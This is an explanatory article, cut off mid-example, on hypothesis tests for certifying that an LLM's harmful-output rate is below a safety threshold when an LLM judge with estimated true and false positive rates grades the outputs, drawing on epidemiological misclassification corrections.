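# Testing whether an LLM's failure rate is below a safety threshold when the judge's error rates are estimated

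## The claim being tested and why the judge's errors matter

Before releasing a large language model (LLM), a developer may want to claim that it gives harmful or otherwise unacceptable output less often than some limit, for instance in fewer than 5% of its answers. Outside auditors may want to check that claim. Nobody can inspect every answer the model will ever give, so the claim has to rest on a sample, and samples can mislead. Statisticians handle this with a hypothesis test, which is a decision rule fixed before anyone sees the data. The rule keeps the chance of approving a model that fails too often below a set figure.

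People are the usual authority on whether an LLM's output is acceptable, but their time is expensive. Evaluators therefore give most of the grading to another LLM, the judge, which labels thousands of outputs cheaply but gets some of them wrong. They estimate how often it errs from a small set of outputs that people have also labelled, so the estimates are rough. The statistical problem is to limit the risk of approving an unsafe model, given both the judge's errors and the uncertainty about how often it makes them.

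### The hypotheses and the two errors

The claim concerns the failure rate, R, which is the probability that the model's output to a prompt drawn from a stated population is a failure according to human labels. An evaluator has to name the population because R depends on it. The same model may fail on one in a thousand everyday requests and on one in ten prompts written to provoke it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a clean result on one population puts no upper limit on the harm rate in another without an added assumption that links the two. All the failures might occur on prompts of a kind that is rare in the first population but makes up most of the second.

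The failure rate also depends on whether one counts prompts or responses. In its model card for Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but a reader can estimate only the share of prompts that draw at least one harmful response in five (about 1.2%), not the share of responses that are harmful.

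As for the human labels, the usual treatment takes them as the truth. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, do so explicitly, and they warn that any bias in the annotations passes into the certificate. They pose the LLM problem as a certification test with two hypotheses:

H0 (null hypothesis): R ≥ α

H1 (alternative): R < α

The developer must show that the model's failure rate is below the safety threshold, α. Textbooks often use α for the significance level, which here is ζ. Certifying the model means rejecting H0.

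The null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, because a test keeps the null until the data refute it. A model with too little data is therefore not certified. Suppose an evaluator instead took "the model is safe" as the null and passed every model that the data did not prove unsafe. With a failure limit of α = 5% and ten labelled outputs, rejecting safety at the 5% significance level would take at least three failures. A model that fails 15% of the time, three times the limit, would pass 82% of the time, and its developer would have little reason to collect more data. When the null is that the model is unsafe, ten outputs are too few to certify any model, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 5% would produce ten clean outputs 60% of the time.

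The test can make two kinds of error. False certification, the type-I error, means declaring the failure rate below α when it is α or higher, which may put an unsafe model in front of users. The significance level ζ, customarily 0.05, is the largest probability of this error that the evaluator permits. Missed certification, the type-II error, means failing to certify a model whose failure rate is below α, which can delay or prevent the release of a useful model. The test's power is the probability that it certifies a model whose failure rate is below α. The design doesn't automatically limit the probability of missed certification, so the evaluator controls it by choosing the sample size.

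The null hypothesis covers every failure rate from α upwards, and the limit ζ has to hold for all of them. It is enough to check the limit at exactly α, because a model that fails more often is less likely to show few failures in a sample, and so less likely to pass. For example, the probability of 59 clean outputs in a row is 4.8% if the model fails 5% of the time, 2.6% if it fails 6% of the time and 0.2% if it fails 10% of the time.

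### Testing with human labels alone

Consider first an evaluator without a judge. People label n outputs, and the evaluator certifies the model if few enough of them are failures. In the simplest version of this human-only test, "few enough" means none. If the outputs are independent, a model that fails at rate α gives n clean outputs with probability (1 − α)^n. False certification therefore stays at or below ζ once

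(1 − α)^n ≤ ζ, or equivalently n ≥ ln ζ / ln(1 − α).

For α = 5% and ζ = 0.05, the test needs 59 clean outputs, because with 58 the probability is still 5.1%. For α = 1%, it needs 299.

These figures are much older than LLMs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers the side effect being studied. In its example, seven patients without hearing loss are enough to claim, at 90% confidence, that the rate of hearing loss is below the 31% expected from the standard treatment. The paper also warns against concluding from a short record without side effects that a treatment is harmless. A guideline for medical devices in Quality Magazine, a trade publication, calls for 299 defect-free samples where the risk to patients is high and 59 where it is medium.

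The test needs roughly 3/α labels, where α is the threshold. Kaur calculates that it takes 2,995 clean prompts for a harm rate of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The 5% significance level is a convention, and Kaur derives an alternative from how bad each of the two errors would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, should wait until the evidence makes the odds 100 to 1 in favor of safety. Distinguishing a 0.5% harm rate from a 1% rate by that standard takes 915 clean prompts.

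These numbers are minimums. The zero-failure rule protects users well but often rejects good models, because a single failure is enough to reject one. A model that fails 1% of the time, a fifth of the 5% threshold, has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 outputs without a failure. The evaluator can raise the model's chance of passing, called the test's power, by labelling more outputs and allowing a failure or two. Allowing one failure in 93 outputs keeps false certification just under 5% and raises the power for this model to 76%, and allowing two in 124 raises it to 87%. The evaluator has to choose one of these plans beforehand, because moving to the next plan after a failure would increase the risk of false certification.

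Feng and colleagues write the human-only test in a form that covers any number of failures. It certifies the model when the observed share of failures is at or below

α − 1.645·√(α(1 − α)/n)

at ζ = 0.05. This version rests on a normal approximation, which is poor when failures are very few. At α = 5% it would certify after 52 clean outputs, and a model at exactly 5% produces such a run 6.9% of the time. For small samples the binomial calculation that gives 59 is the safer one.

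Both versions need independent outputs. Test prompts often come in families written from one template, and a model that handles one member of a family tends to handle the others. Kaur applies the standard survey correction. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, the effective sample size is the nominal size divided by 1.9. By this rough estimate, 299 prompts provide as much information as about 157 independent ones.

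So a developer who wants to show with decent power that a model's failure rate is below 1% needs several hundred human labels, and a threshold of 0.1% requires thousands. Each new version of the model needs new labels, because its failure rate may differ. Feng and colleagues describe human evaluation as slow, costly and hard to scale to the sample sizes needed for reliable conclusions, and this is the main reason evaluators turn to judges.

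### The judge and the flag rate

The judge either flags an output as a failure or marks it as acceptable. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags an output that is a failure by the human standard. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags an output that is acceptable by that standard. A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

The evaluator then works with two samples. The judged sample is large, with n_J outputs that only the judge has labelled. Both people and the judge have labelled the small calibration sample, which contains n1 true failures and n0 acceptable outputs. The estimate of TPR is the share of the n1 failures that the judge flagged, and the estimate of FPR is the share of the n0 acceptable outputs that it flagged. For a model worth certifying, n1 is usually tiny, since 200 random outputs from a model that fails 5% of the time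 include about ten failures. Both samples should come from the population in the claim, because a judge's error rates can change with the material it grades.

What the judged sample reveals directly is the flag rate, R_J, the probability that the judge flags an output. A flagged output is either a failure that the judge caught or an acceptable output that it flagged by mistake. The first has probability R·TPR, the chance that the output is a failure times the chance that the judge flags a failure. The second has probability (1 − R)·FPR. No output can be both, so by the law of total probability the two add up:

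R_J = R·TPR + (1 − R)·FPR

The same identity can be written as R_J = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·R, which is linear in R. A model that never fails still has a flag rate of FPR, and each additional percentage point of true failures raises the flag rate by TPR − FPR percentage points. As long as TPR is larger than FPR, a higher failure rate means a higher flag rate, so a model with a failure rate of exactly α remains the worst case when a judge does the grading. If TPR equals FPR, the flag rate is the same at every failure rate, so the flags carry no information about the model.

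### What goes wrong when evaluators take the flags as truth

One shortcut is to ignore TPR and FPR, treat every flag as a failure and run the human-only test on the judged sample. Feng and colleagues say that current practice mostly treats judge output as ground truth, which they call "blind trust". With α = 5%, ζ = 0.05 and n_J = 10,000, the shortcut certifies any model whose flag rate in the sample is below 4.64%.

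If a model fails exactly 5% of the time, 10,000 outputs will contain about 500 failures. A lenient judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.001 will flag about 400 of them, along with nine or ten of the 9,500 acceptable outputs. The flag rate is then 4.1%, well below the limit, and the uncorrected test certifies the model about 99.7% of the time, while the evaluator believes this probability is at most 5%.

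A strict judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02 flags 450 of the 500 failures but also 190 acceptable outputs. The flag rate is 6.4%, so the test almost never certifies the model. That verdict is correct, but the test also rejects many safe models, as the following calculation shows for a range of true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Flag rate, lenient judge | Chance of certification | Flag rate, strict judge | Chance of certification |
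|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7% | over 99.9% | 3.8% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 2.5% | over 99.9% | 4.6% | about 51% |
| 4% | 3.3% | over 99.9% | 5.5% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 4.1% | 99.7% | 6.4% | under 0.01% |
| 5.5% | 4.5% | about 77% | 6.8% | under 0.01% |
| 6% | 4.9% | about 12% | 7.3% | under 0.01% |

A model that fails 4% of the time meets the standard but has no realistic chance of passing the test with the strict judge. If the judge's FPR were 5%, even a flawless model would fail the test nearly every time.

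Collecting more judged outputs does not correct the judge's bias. With 1,000 judged outputs instead of 10,000, the lenient judge leads to false certification a little over a third of the time, because the estimate is still noisy. A larger sample reduces the noise but not the bias, so the probability of false certification approaches 100%. High agreement with human labels does not prevent false certification either. When a model fails 5% of the time, the lenient judge matches the human label on 98.9% of outputs and the strict judge on 97.6%, yet the lenient judge lets the unsafe model through. Its missed failures barely lower its agreement score because nearly all outputs are acceptable.

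For a model whose true failure rate is exactly α, the judge lowers the measured failure rate by α(1 − TPR) through missed failures and raises it by FPR(1 − α) through false alarms. If FPR(1 − α) is smaller than α(1 − TPR), as for the lenient judge (0.00095 against 0.01), the model looks safer than it is, and the uncorrected test exceeds its permitted risk of false certification. If FPR(1 − α) is larger, as for the strict judge (0.019 against 0.005), the test stays within that limit but certifies fewer safe models. The uncorrected test works as intended only when the two quantities are equal. With α = 5% and a TPR of 0.8, that requires an FPR of 1.05%, and the required FPR changes with the threshold.

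Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reach the same condition by studying estimation. They write it for accuracy, but in terms of failures, the flag rate understates R when R is above FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR) and overstates it below that point. The crossover is about 0.5% for the lenient judge, so almost every model with a worrying failure rate looks better than it is. For the strict judge it is 16.7%. Lee and colleagues add that some reported improvements between models may come from judge errors of this kind.

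### Where the correction comes from

Epidemiologists faced the same problem with screening tests, which miss some patients and alarm some healthy people. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Sensitivity in their setting corresponds to TPR, and specificity to 1 − FPR. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the identity above by solving for the true rate:

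R = (R_J − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The formula recovers the true rate of 5% from the lenient judge's flag rate of 4.1%. Lee and colleagues build on this estimator for LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also presents it.

The correction is reliable only if the error rates used in it are well estimated. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the rapid test's specificity, which the validation study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

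The test has a precedent in veterinary epidemiology. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve* describes the method of Cameron and Baldock (1998), which declares a population free of an infection by rejecting the null hypothesis that prevalence is at or above a chosen level. The null hypothesis is rejected only if the number of positive results is at or below a cut-point that allows for the diagnostic test's errors. In a similar scheme for tapeworm infection, *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* allows a claim that prevalence is below 1% with up to 14 positives among 500 people (nearly 3%), because many of those positives will be false. According to the same work, anyone who underestimates the diagnostic test's specificity will set the cut-point too high and may wrongly declare a region free of disease.

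That danger also applies to LLM judges, because an evaluator who overestimates the FPR will dismiss real failures as false alarms. Cameron and Baldock's method takes the error rates as known, whereas Feng and colleagues estimate them from the calibration sample. They compare the observed flag rate with the converted threshold, which is the flag rate expected of a model that fails at exactly α. They require an extra margin because that threshold is itself an estimate.

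## Computing the rejection threshold with the calibration variance included

The evaluator sets the rejection threshold, c, by subtracting a margin from the converted threshold, α′, which is the flag rate of a model that fails at exactly α. The margin has to cover both chance variation in the judged sample and errors in the estimates of TPR and FPR.

Suppose an evaluator wants to certify a model at α = 5% and ζ = 0.05. The judge has labelled 10,000 of the model's outputs. In the calibration sample, it flagged 54 of 60 true failures and 10 of 500 acceptable outputs.

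### The procedure

Feng and colleagues set out the test as an algorithm, which runs as follows with these numbers.

1. **Estimate the judge's error rates.** The evaluator runs the judge on the outputs that people have labelled and counts its flags. The estimate of TPR is 54/60 = 90%, and the estimate of FPR is 10/500 = 2%.
2. **Convert the threshold.** α′ = α·TPR + (1 − α)·FPR = 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.4%. Of these 6.4 points, 4.5 come from failures that the judge catches and 1.9 from false alarms.
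3. **Compute the observed flag rate.** Suppose the judge flagged 560 of the 10,000 outputs, or 5.6%.
4. **Compute the rejection threshold.** With the estimates in place of the true rates,

   c = α′ − 1.645·√V, where

   V = α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n1 + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n0.

A standard normal variable is below −1.645 with probability 5%. Here √V is 0.67 percentage points and the margin is 1.10 points, so c is 5.30%.
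5. **Decide.** The evaluator certifies the model if the observed flag rate is below c. This model does not pass because its rate of 5.6% is above 5.30%. It would have needed 529 flags or fewer.

The formula for c doesn't use the observed flag rate, so an evaluator can calculate c and write it down before the judge grades any of the 10,000 outputs. This removes the temptation to adjust c afterwards.

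A random sample of 560 outputs from a model that fails 5% of the time would contain about 28 failures, so an evaluator with 60 has deliberately collected extra ones. This is legitimate because the TPR estimate uses only failures and the FPR estimate uses only acceptable outputs. But the added failures must resemble the model's own, and the evaluator must not have used the judge's flags to find them.

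The sentence after the formula in Feng and colleagues misprints the last variance as FPR(1 − TPR), so code for the test should follow the formula instead. In this example, using the misprinted variance would shrink that term to about a tenth of its correct size and raise the probability of false certification from 5% to almost 19%.

### Where the three variance terms come from

The decision depends on the gap between the observed flag rate and the estimated α′. Three sampling errors affect this gap. Let e_J be the error in the observed flag rate, e_T the error in the estimate of TPR and e_F the error in the estimate of FPR. Substituting them into the definitions gives

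observed flag rate − estimated α′ = (R_J − α′) + e_J − α·e_T − (1 − α)·e_F.

For a borderline model, R_J equals α′, so the first bracket is zero and only the errors remain. These errors are independent because the judged sample is separate from the calibration sample, and TPR and FPR are estimated from different outputs within the calibration sample. Their variances therefore add, each multiplied by the square of its error's weight, which removes the minus signs. Each error is that of a sample proportion, which has variance p(1 − p)/n, so V is the sum of the three resulting terms.

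The weights are α for TPR and 1 − α for FPR because TPR applies to a borderline model's failures, which are 5% of its outputs, and FPR applies to the other 95%. An error of one percentage point in the estimated TPR therefore moves the expected flag rate by 0.05 points, while the same error in FPR moves it by 0.95 points.

| Source of error | Standard error of the estimate | Weight | Effect on the gap | Share of V |
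|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate in the judged sample | 0.24 points | 1 | 0.24 points | 13% |
| TPR | 3.87 points | 0.05 | 0.19 points | 8% |
| FPR | 0.63 points | 0.95 | 0.59 points | 78% |

In this example, FPR accounts for nearly ten times as much of the variance as TPR, even though the standard error of TPR is six times as large. Labelling more acceptable outputs would therefore reduce V far more than labelling more failures, which an evaluator who looked only at the standard errors might choose to do.

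The margin contains estimates, so it also varies from one calibration sample to the next. Feng and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to show that this variation shrinks faster than the three main errors as the samples grow, although the normal approximation may be poor with small samples. They also tested the calibration estimates on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, using between 25 and 100 human labels and 1,000 repetitions at each size. The estimates of TPR and FPR stayed steady on average, and their standard deviations fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of labels, as the formula assumes.

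*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* weights the two calibration variances by the failure rate and its complement, without squaring these weights. The squared and unsquared formulas agree when the calibration sample is random, as that paper assumes. If people label m random outputs from a borderline model, n1 is about α·m, so α²/n1 is about α/m. The squared version also works when the evaluator has collected extra failures, as in the example.

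### Why more judged outputs stop helping

The judge's 10,000 labels enter V only through the first term. If the judge graded ten times as many outputs, that term would fall to a tenth of its size, but the other two would not change, because they depend on n1 and n0, the numbers of failures and acceptable outputs that people have labelled. The additional outputs would have no human labels, so we could use them to estimate more precisely how often the judge flags this model's outputs, but not how many of those flags are right.

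The calibration variance therefore limits the test's power. Even with unlimited judged outputs, c would rise only from 5.30% to 5.37%. If the judge's true rates are 90% and 2%, a model that fails 4% of the time passes about 37% of the time with 10,000 judged outputs and about 41% of the time with infinitely many. Lee and colleagues similarly observe that, with unlimited judged outputs, the length of a confidence interval depends only on the size of the calibration sample.

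The known-rates test, which Feng and colleagues call the oracle, shows how much power is lost to this uncertainty. It uses the true TPR and FPR, so it drops the last two terms of V. With 10,000 judged outputs, it certifies the same model with a 4% failure rate 98% of the time. As the judged sample grows, its power approaches 100% for every failure rate below α, while the variance-corrected test's power levels off. Feng and colleagues prove that the known-rates test always has more power than the variance-corrected test when the judged sample is large enough. They present it as a benchmark because nobody knows the true rates.

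Even with its larger margin, the variance-corrected test improves on treating flags as failures. The judge in this example has the same error rates as the strict judge discussed earlier. When flags from that judge counted as failures, a model with a 4% failure rate had less than one chance in 10,000 of passing, and a model with a 3% failure rate had about a 51% chance. With the variance-corrected test, their chances are 37% and 84%.

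### What happens if the evaluator omits the calibration variance

An evaluator who converts the threshold correctly may still mistakenly use the known-rates formula, which treats the estimates of TPR and FPR as exact. In the example, this mistake shrinks the margin from 1.10 to 0.40 percentage points and raises c to 6.00%, so the model with 560 flags passes.

The smaller margin is 1.645 times the standard error from the judged sample alone. But the gap between the observed flag rate and the estimated α′ has a standard error of 0.67 points, so the margin is only 0.6 standard errors of that gap. The probability of certifying a borderline model is therefore about 27%, the chance that a normal variable falls more than 0.6 standard errors below its mean. The evaluator intended 5%.

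A larger judged sample makes the mistake worse. The following calculation holds the calibration sample fixed and varies n_J. It converts each c to a failure rate by substituting c for the flag rate in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

| Judged outputs | c with calibration variance | As a failure rate | c without it | As a failure rate | False certification without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.76% | 3.14% | 5.13% | 3.55% | 10% |
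| 10,000 | 5.30% | 3.74% | 6.00% | 4.54% | 27% |
| 100,000 | 5.36% | 3.82% | 6.27% | 4.86% | 42% |
| No limit | 5.37% | 3.83% | 6.40% | 5.00% | 50% |

With 10,000 judged outputs, the variance-corrected test requires the model's estimated failure rate to be below 3.74%, which is 1.26 percentage points under the 5% safety threshold. Without the calibration variance, the test accepts estimates up to 4.54%. As the judged sample grows, that cutoff approaches 5%, and a model whose true failure rate is 5% then passes whenever the calibration errors happen to favor it, which is about half the time. Judged outputs cost little, so an evaluator may collect 100,000 of them and mistake the narrow margin for precision.

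A similar problem arises when epidemiologists estimate disease prevalence. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity and Sensitivity* (2020) simulates an antibody survey to compare several ways of computing a 95% confidence interval for prevalence. Some use a bootstrap, which regenerates the data many times to see how much the estimate varies. The bootstraps that held the observed share of positive tests fixed while varying other quantities could produce intervals that were too narrow. That share corresponds to the flag rate, not the judge's error rates, but in both cases treating an estimate as exact makes the result look more certain than it is.

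### How the test relates to the Rogan–Gladen estimate

Lee and colleagues start from the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the failure rate, (R_J − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), with all three quantities estimated. For 560 flags it gives (5.6% − 2%)/88% = 4.1%. To find its variance they use the delta method, which approximates a complicated function of several estimates by a straight line near the true values. The slope in each direction tells how strongly an error in that estimate affects the result:

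- with respect to the flag rate, 1/(TPR − FPR);
- with respect to TPR, −R/(TPR − FPR);
- with respect to FPR, −(1 − R)/(TPR − FPR).

Squaring each slope, multiplying it by the variance of the estimate concerned and adding up the results gives

Var(R) ≈ [R_J(1 − R_J)/n_J + R²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n1 + (1 − R)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n0] / (TPR − FPR)².

Lee and colleagues work with accuracy, so their specificity (the probability that the judge recognizes an incorrect answer) is TPR here, and their sensitivity is 1 − FPR.

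At R = α, the bracket equals V. So if the estimated TPR exceeds the estimated FPR, subtracting FPR from both sides of the certification rule and dividing by TPR − FPR gives an equivalent rule: certify if the Rogan–Gladen estimate is below α − 1.645·√V/(TPR − FPR). In the example, this limit is 3.74%, as in the table. Comparing flag rates therefore leads to the same decision as comparing estimated failure rates if both use V.

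The two approaches evaluate the variance at different failure rates. The test uses α, because false certification is most likely for a borderline model and the margin has to be correct in that case. Lee and colleagues need an interval around the failure rate, whatever it turns out to be, so they use the estimate. This makes little difference in the example. A one-sided bound built from their variance, without their small-sample adjustments, would certify the model with up to 531 flags instead of 529.

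*Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) explains that a confidence interval can consist of all the values that a test does not reject. An evaluator can therefore find a confidence bound by running the present test at many thresholds. If the judge had flagged 450 outputs, the estimated failure rate would be 2.8%, and the lowest threshold at which the model passes would be about 4.1%. That 4.1% is an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is more informative than saying only that the model passed at 5%.

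DiCiccio and colleagues also analyze a real survey with the same structure. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,300 people in Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 were positive. The antibody test had given 2 false positives in 401 samples from before the pandemic and had detected 103 of 122 confirmed cases. The corrected prevalence is 1.2%, with a delta-method interval from 0.3% to 2.2%. About 72% of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate, 27% from the survey and only 1% from estimating the false negative rate, so surveying more people would have narrowed the interval only slightly. When DiCiccio and colleagues simulated surveys of this kind, the nominal 95% delta-method interval contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

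Comparing flag rates directly still has practical advantages over dividing by TPR − FPR. For example, the estimated α′ is unbiased at any sample size because it is a weighted sum of two proportions, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate is slightly biased because it is a ratio. The bias in this example is only about 0.005 percentage points.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate can also be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the observed positive rate is lower than the false positive rate, and that a negative prevalence is meaningless. If the judge flagged only 180 of the 10,000 outputs, the estimated failure rate would be −0.2%. The model would still be certified, because the 1.8% flag rate is below the 5.30% threshold. But a flag rate far below the estimated FPR would be a warning, because no failure rate can produce it if the judge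 behaves the same way on both samples.

The advantage is clearest with a weak judge. Suppose the judge flagged 12 of the 60 failures (20%) and 75 of the 500 acceptable outputs (15%). Dividing by the 5-point difference multiplies every error by 20, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate becomes about 32 percentage points. The test remains well behaved, with α′ at 15.25% and c at 12.65%. But c is now below the judge's estimated false positive rate, so even a model that never fails would pass only about 7% of the time. Before collecting the judged sample, an evaluator can check for this problem by testing whether α(TPR − FPR) is larger than the margin. In the main example, α(TPR − FPR) is 4.4 points and the margin is 1.10.

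If the judge's TPR equaled its FPR, the test would certify every model about 5% of the time, whatever its failure rate. It would still rarely certify an unsafe model, but it couldn't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. If TPR were lower than FPR, models that fail more often would be flagged less often and pass more easily, so Feng and colleagues assume that TPR exceeds FPR.

### Which estimation errors are dangerous

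Overestimating the judge's TPR or FPR raises α′, and usually c as well, which makes false certification more likely. An evaluator who overestimates TPR attributes a low number of flags to a low failure rate when the judge is missing failures. An evaluator who overestimates FPR mistakes real failures for false alarms. Underestimating either rate lowers c and reduces the test's power.

Suppose the judge's true rates are 90% for failures and 2% for acceptable outputs, but by chance it flags 14 of the 500 acceptable outputs in the calibration sample instead of the expected 10. It would flag 14 or more in about 13% of calibration samples. The estimated FPR is then 2.8%, and an evaluator who omits the calibration variance sets c at 6.74%. A borderline model, with a true flag rate of 6.4%, passes more than 90% of the time. With the calibration variance included, c is 5.89% and the same model passes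 about 2% of the time.

For some calibration samples, even the larger margin is too small. If the judge flags 18 of the 500 acceptable outputs, c rises to 6.51% and a borderline model passes about two times in three. Only about 1.3% of calibration samples are this bad or worse. The test's 5% limit is an average over all the calibration samples the evaluator might have drawn, and the evaluator can't tell whether their own sample is one of the bad ones.

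An error in the other direction delays good models. If the judge happens to flag only 6 of the 500 acceptable outputs, c falls to 4.73%. A model with a true failure rate of 3.5% would then pass about 6% of the time, compared with 84% if the estimates had been correct.

A higher estimate of FPR also widens the margin, which offsets part of the rise in α′. When the estimate goes from 2% to 2.8%, α′ rises by 0.76 points but c by only 0.60. An overestimate of TPR narrows the margin instead, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. If the judge had flagged all 60 failures, α′ would have risen by 0.50 points and c by 0.54, since the formula would have treated a TPR of 100% estimated from 60 outputs as certain. Lee and colleagues avoid a variance of zero by adding one flagged and one unflagged output to each half of the calibration sample before they compute their interval.

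Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, criticize both the Rogan–Gladen correction and the variance-corrected test for estimating the judge's error rates first and correcting afterwards, which makes the result sensitive to noise when calibration data are scarce. They instead estimate the failure rate jointly with TPR and FPR, restricting both rates to ranges derived from the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces variance, and on their data it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that do not split the outputs into groups. Mean squared error is an incomplete measure for certification, however, because it penalizes overestimates of the failure rate as much as underestimates, and only underestimates let an unsafe model pass.

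Feng and colleagues suggest a simpler restriction for evaluators who already know something about the judge, such as that its TPR is above 80% or its FPR is below 20%. The evaluator moves any estimate outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. This can reduce the variance, but setting the lower limit on TPR too high makes false certification more likely. If the judge really catches 60% of failures, a lower limit of 80% raises α′ by a percentage point, nearly as much as the margin in the example. Setting the upper limit on FPR too low is less harmful because it mostly reduces power.

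## How well the normal-approximation test controls false certification

The variance-corrected test should certify a borderline model, one that fails at exactly α, no more than 5% of the time. The 5% limit assumes that the gap between the observed flag rate and the estimated α′ follows a normal distribution with a known standard error. But the gap depends on a few small counts, and the evaluator estimates the standard error from those same counts. The actual probability of false certification can therefore be above or below 5%.

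For any given judge, an evaluator can calculate the probability of false certification by adding up the probabilities of all the samples in which the test passes the model. The running example uses 60 failures, 500 acceptable outputs and 10,000 judged outputs. With these sample sizes, a borderline model passes about 3% of the time if the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. If the judge never flags an acceptable output, the model passes about 6% of the time. With only five failures in the calibration sample, it can pass 45% of the time.

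### What the theorem guarantees

Feng and colleagues state their guarantee as Theorem 5.1. Conditional on the calibration sample,

P(false certification) ≤ ζ + O(n_J^(−1/2) + n1^(−1/2) + n0^(−1/2)).

The O means that the excess over ζ is at most some constant times the sum in brackets. The proof runs as follows.

1. It considers only a borderline model, which is the worst case.
2. It writes the rejection threshold in terms of the errors in the estimated TPR and FPR. The estimated α′ is already linear in these errors. The margin is not, because it contains a square root, so the proof replaces it with a Taylor expansion around the true rates and keeps the linear terms.
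3. The test's decision now depends on a weighted sum of independent yes-or-no verdicts from the judge. This sum has a mean close to zero and a variance close to V.
4. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits how far the distribution of such a sum can be from the normal curve. That limit supplies the remainder in the bound.

The theorem is hard to use because it doesn't give the constant. In the running example the sum in brackets is 0.18, so a constant of 1 would allow false certification up to 23% of the time. With that constant, each of the three samples would need 90,000 outputs to reduce the excess to one percentage point.

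We can quantify the fourth step with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which has been proved with a constant of about 0.56 for sums of this kind. In the running example, if we ignore the error from the Taylor expansion, the theorem gives an upper bound of about 17.5% on the false certification rate. The actual rate is about 3%, far below that bound.

The paper's theorem shows only that any excess in the risk of false certification over ζ (here 5%) shrinks towards zero as all three samples grow. An evaluator with 60 labelled failures can't use it to determine whether the risk is 3% or 15%. Yet the abstract claims "finite-sample Type-I error control", and the commentary on the theorem says that the risk is strictly controlled at ζ. Most readers would take this to mean that the risk is at most 5% at the sample sizes they have.

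The constant also depends on the judge. A normal curve describes a count well only if both outcomes occur reasonably often, so the approximation's accuracy depends on the expected number of the rarer outcome. In the running example, we expect the judge to miss about six of the 60 failures and flag about ten of the 500 acceptable outputs. A better judge makes fewer errors, so the evaluator needs more labels before the approximation becomes reliable.

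Feng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that the approximation may lose precision when the calibration set is extremely small (fewer than five labels, for example) or when failures are rare. They suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases. Rare failures matter far more for safety testing, because an evaluator can have a reasonable number of labels and still have very few failures from which to estimate TPR.

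### Why the risk can be above or below 5%

For a judge with a TPR above one half and an FPR below it, overestimating FPR widens the margin, whereas overestimating TPR narrows it. The test therefore falsely certifies less often than its nominal 5% when most of the variance comes from FPR, as in the running example, and more often when most of it comes from TPR and the judged sample. An example of the second case is the 6% rate for a judge that never flags acceptable outputs.

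### The risk for one calibration sample

The wording of Theorem 5.1 suggests a limit on the risk for the calibration sample that the evaluator actually has. But the proof averages over the estimates of TPR and FPR, which would be fixed numbers if the whole calibration sample were fixed. The wording and the proof are consistent if "conditional on the calibration sample" means that the outputs and their human labels are fixed while the judge's verdicts on them are still random. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding in expectation over both samples, which fits the proof better than the theorem's wording does.

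No test of this kind could keep the risk of false certification near 5% for every calibration sample. Once the judge has graded the calibration outputs, the estimates of TPR and FPR are fixed. If the evaluator then collects unlimited judged outputs, the observed flag rate converges to its true value and c converges to a fixed number. A borderline model passes if its true flag rate is below that number and fails otherwise, so its probability of passing is 0 or 1.

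In the running example, suppose the judge flags exactly 54 of the 60 failures, so the TPR estimate is correct. With unlimited judged outputs, a borderline model always passes if the judge flagged 17 or more of the 500 acceptable calibration outputs, and never passes otherwise. About 2.6% of calibration samples have 17 or more such flags. With 10,000 judged outputs, the model's probability of passing rises more gradually with the number of flags, and it exceeds 5% for about 8% of calibration samples.

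This matters most when an evaluator reuses one calibration sample. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 borderline models with the same calibration sample and very large judged samples. At the nominal 5% rate, about one of them should pass on average. But the models share the same calibration errors, so with any given calibration sample the evaluator will certify either none of them or all 20. An auditor who wants protection against an unlucky calibration sample needs a different guarantee, such as a risk of false certification that stays below 5% for all but a stated fraction of calibration samples.

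### A calibration sample with five failures

The worst errors occur when the calibration sample contains few failures and the judge happens to flag them all. Suppose α is 5%, the judge has a TPR of 90%, and the evaluator knows that the judge's FPR is zero. The calibration sample contains five failures, and the judged sample contains 10,000 outputs.

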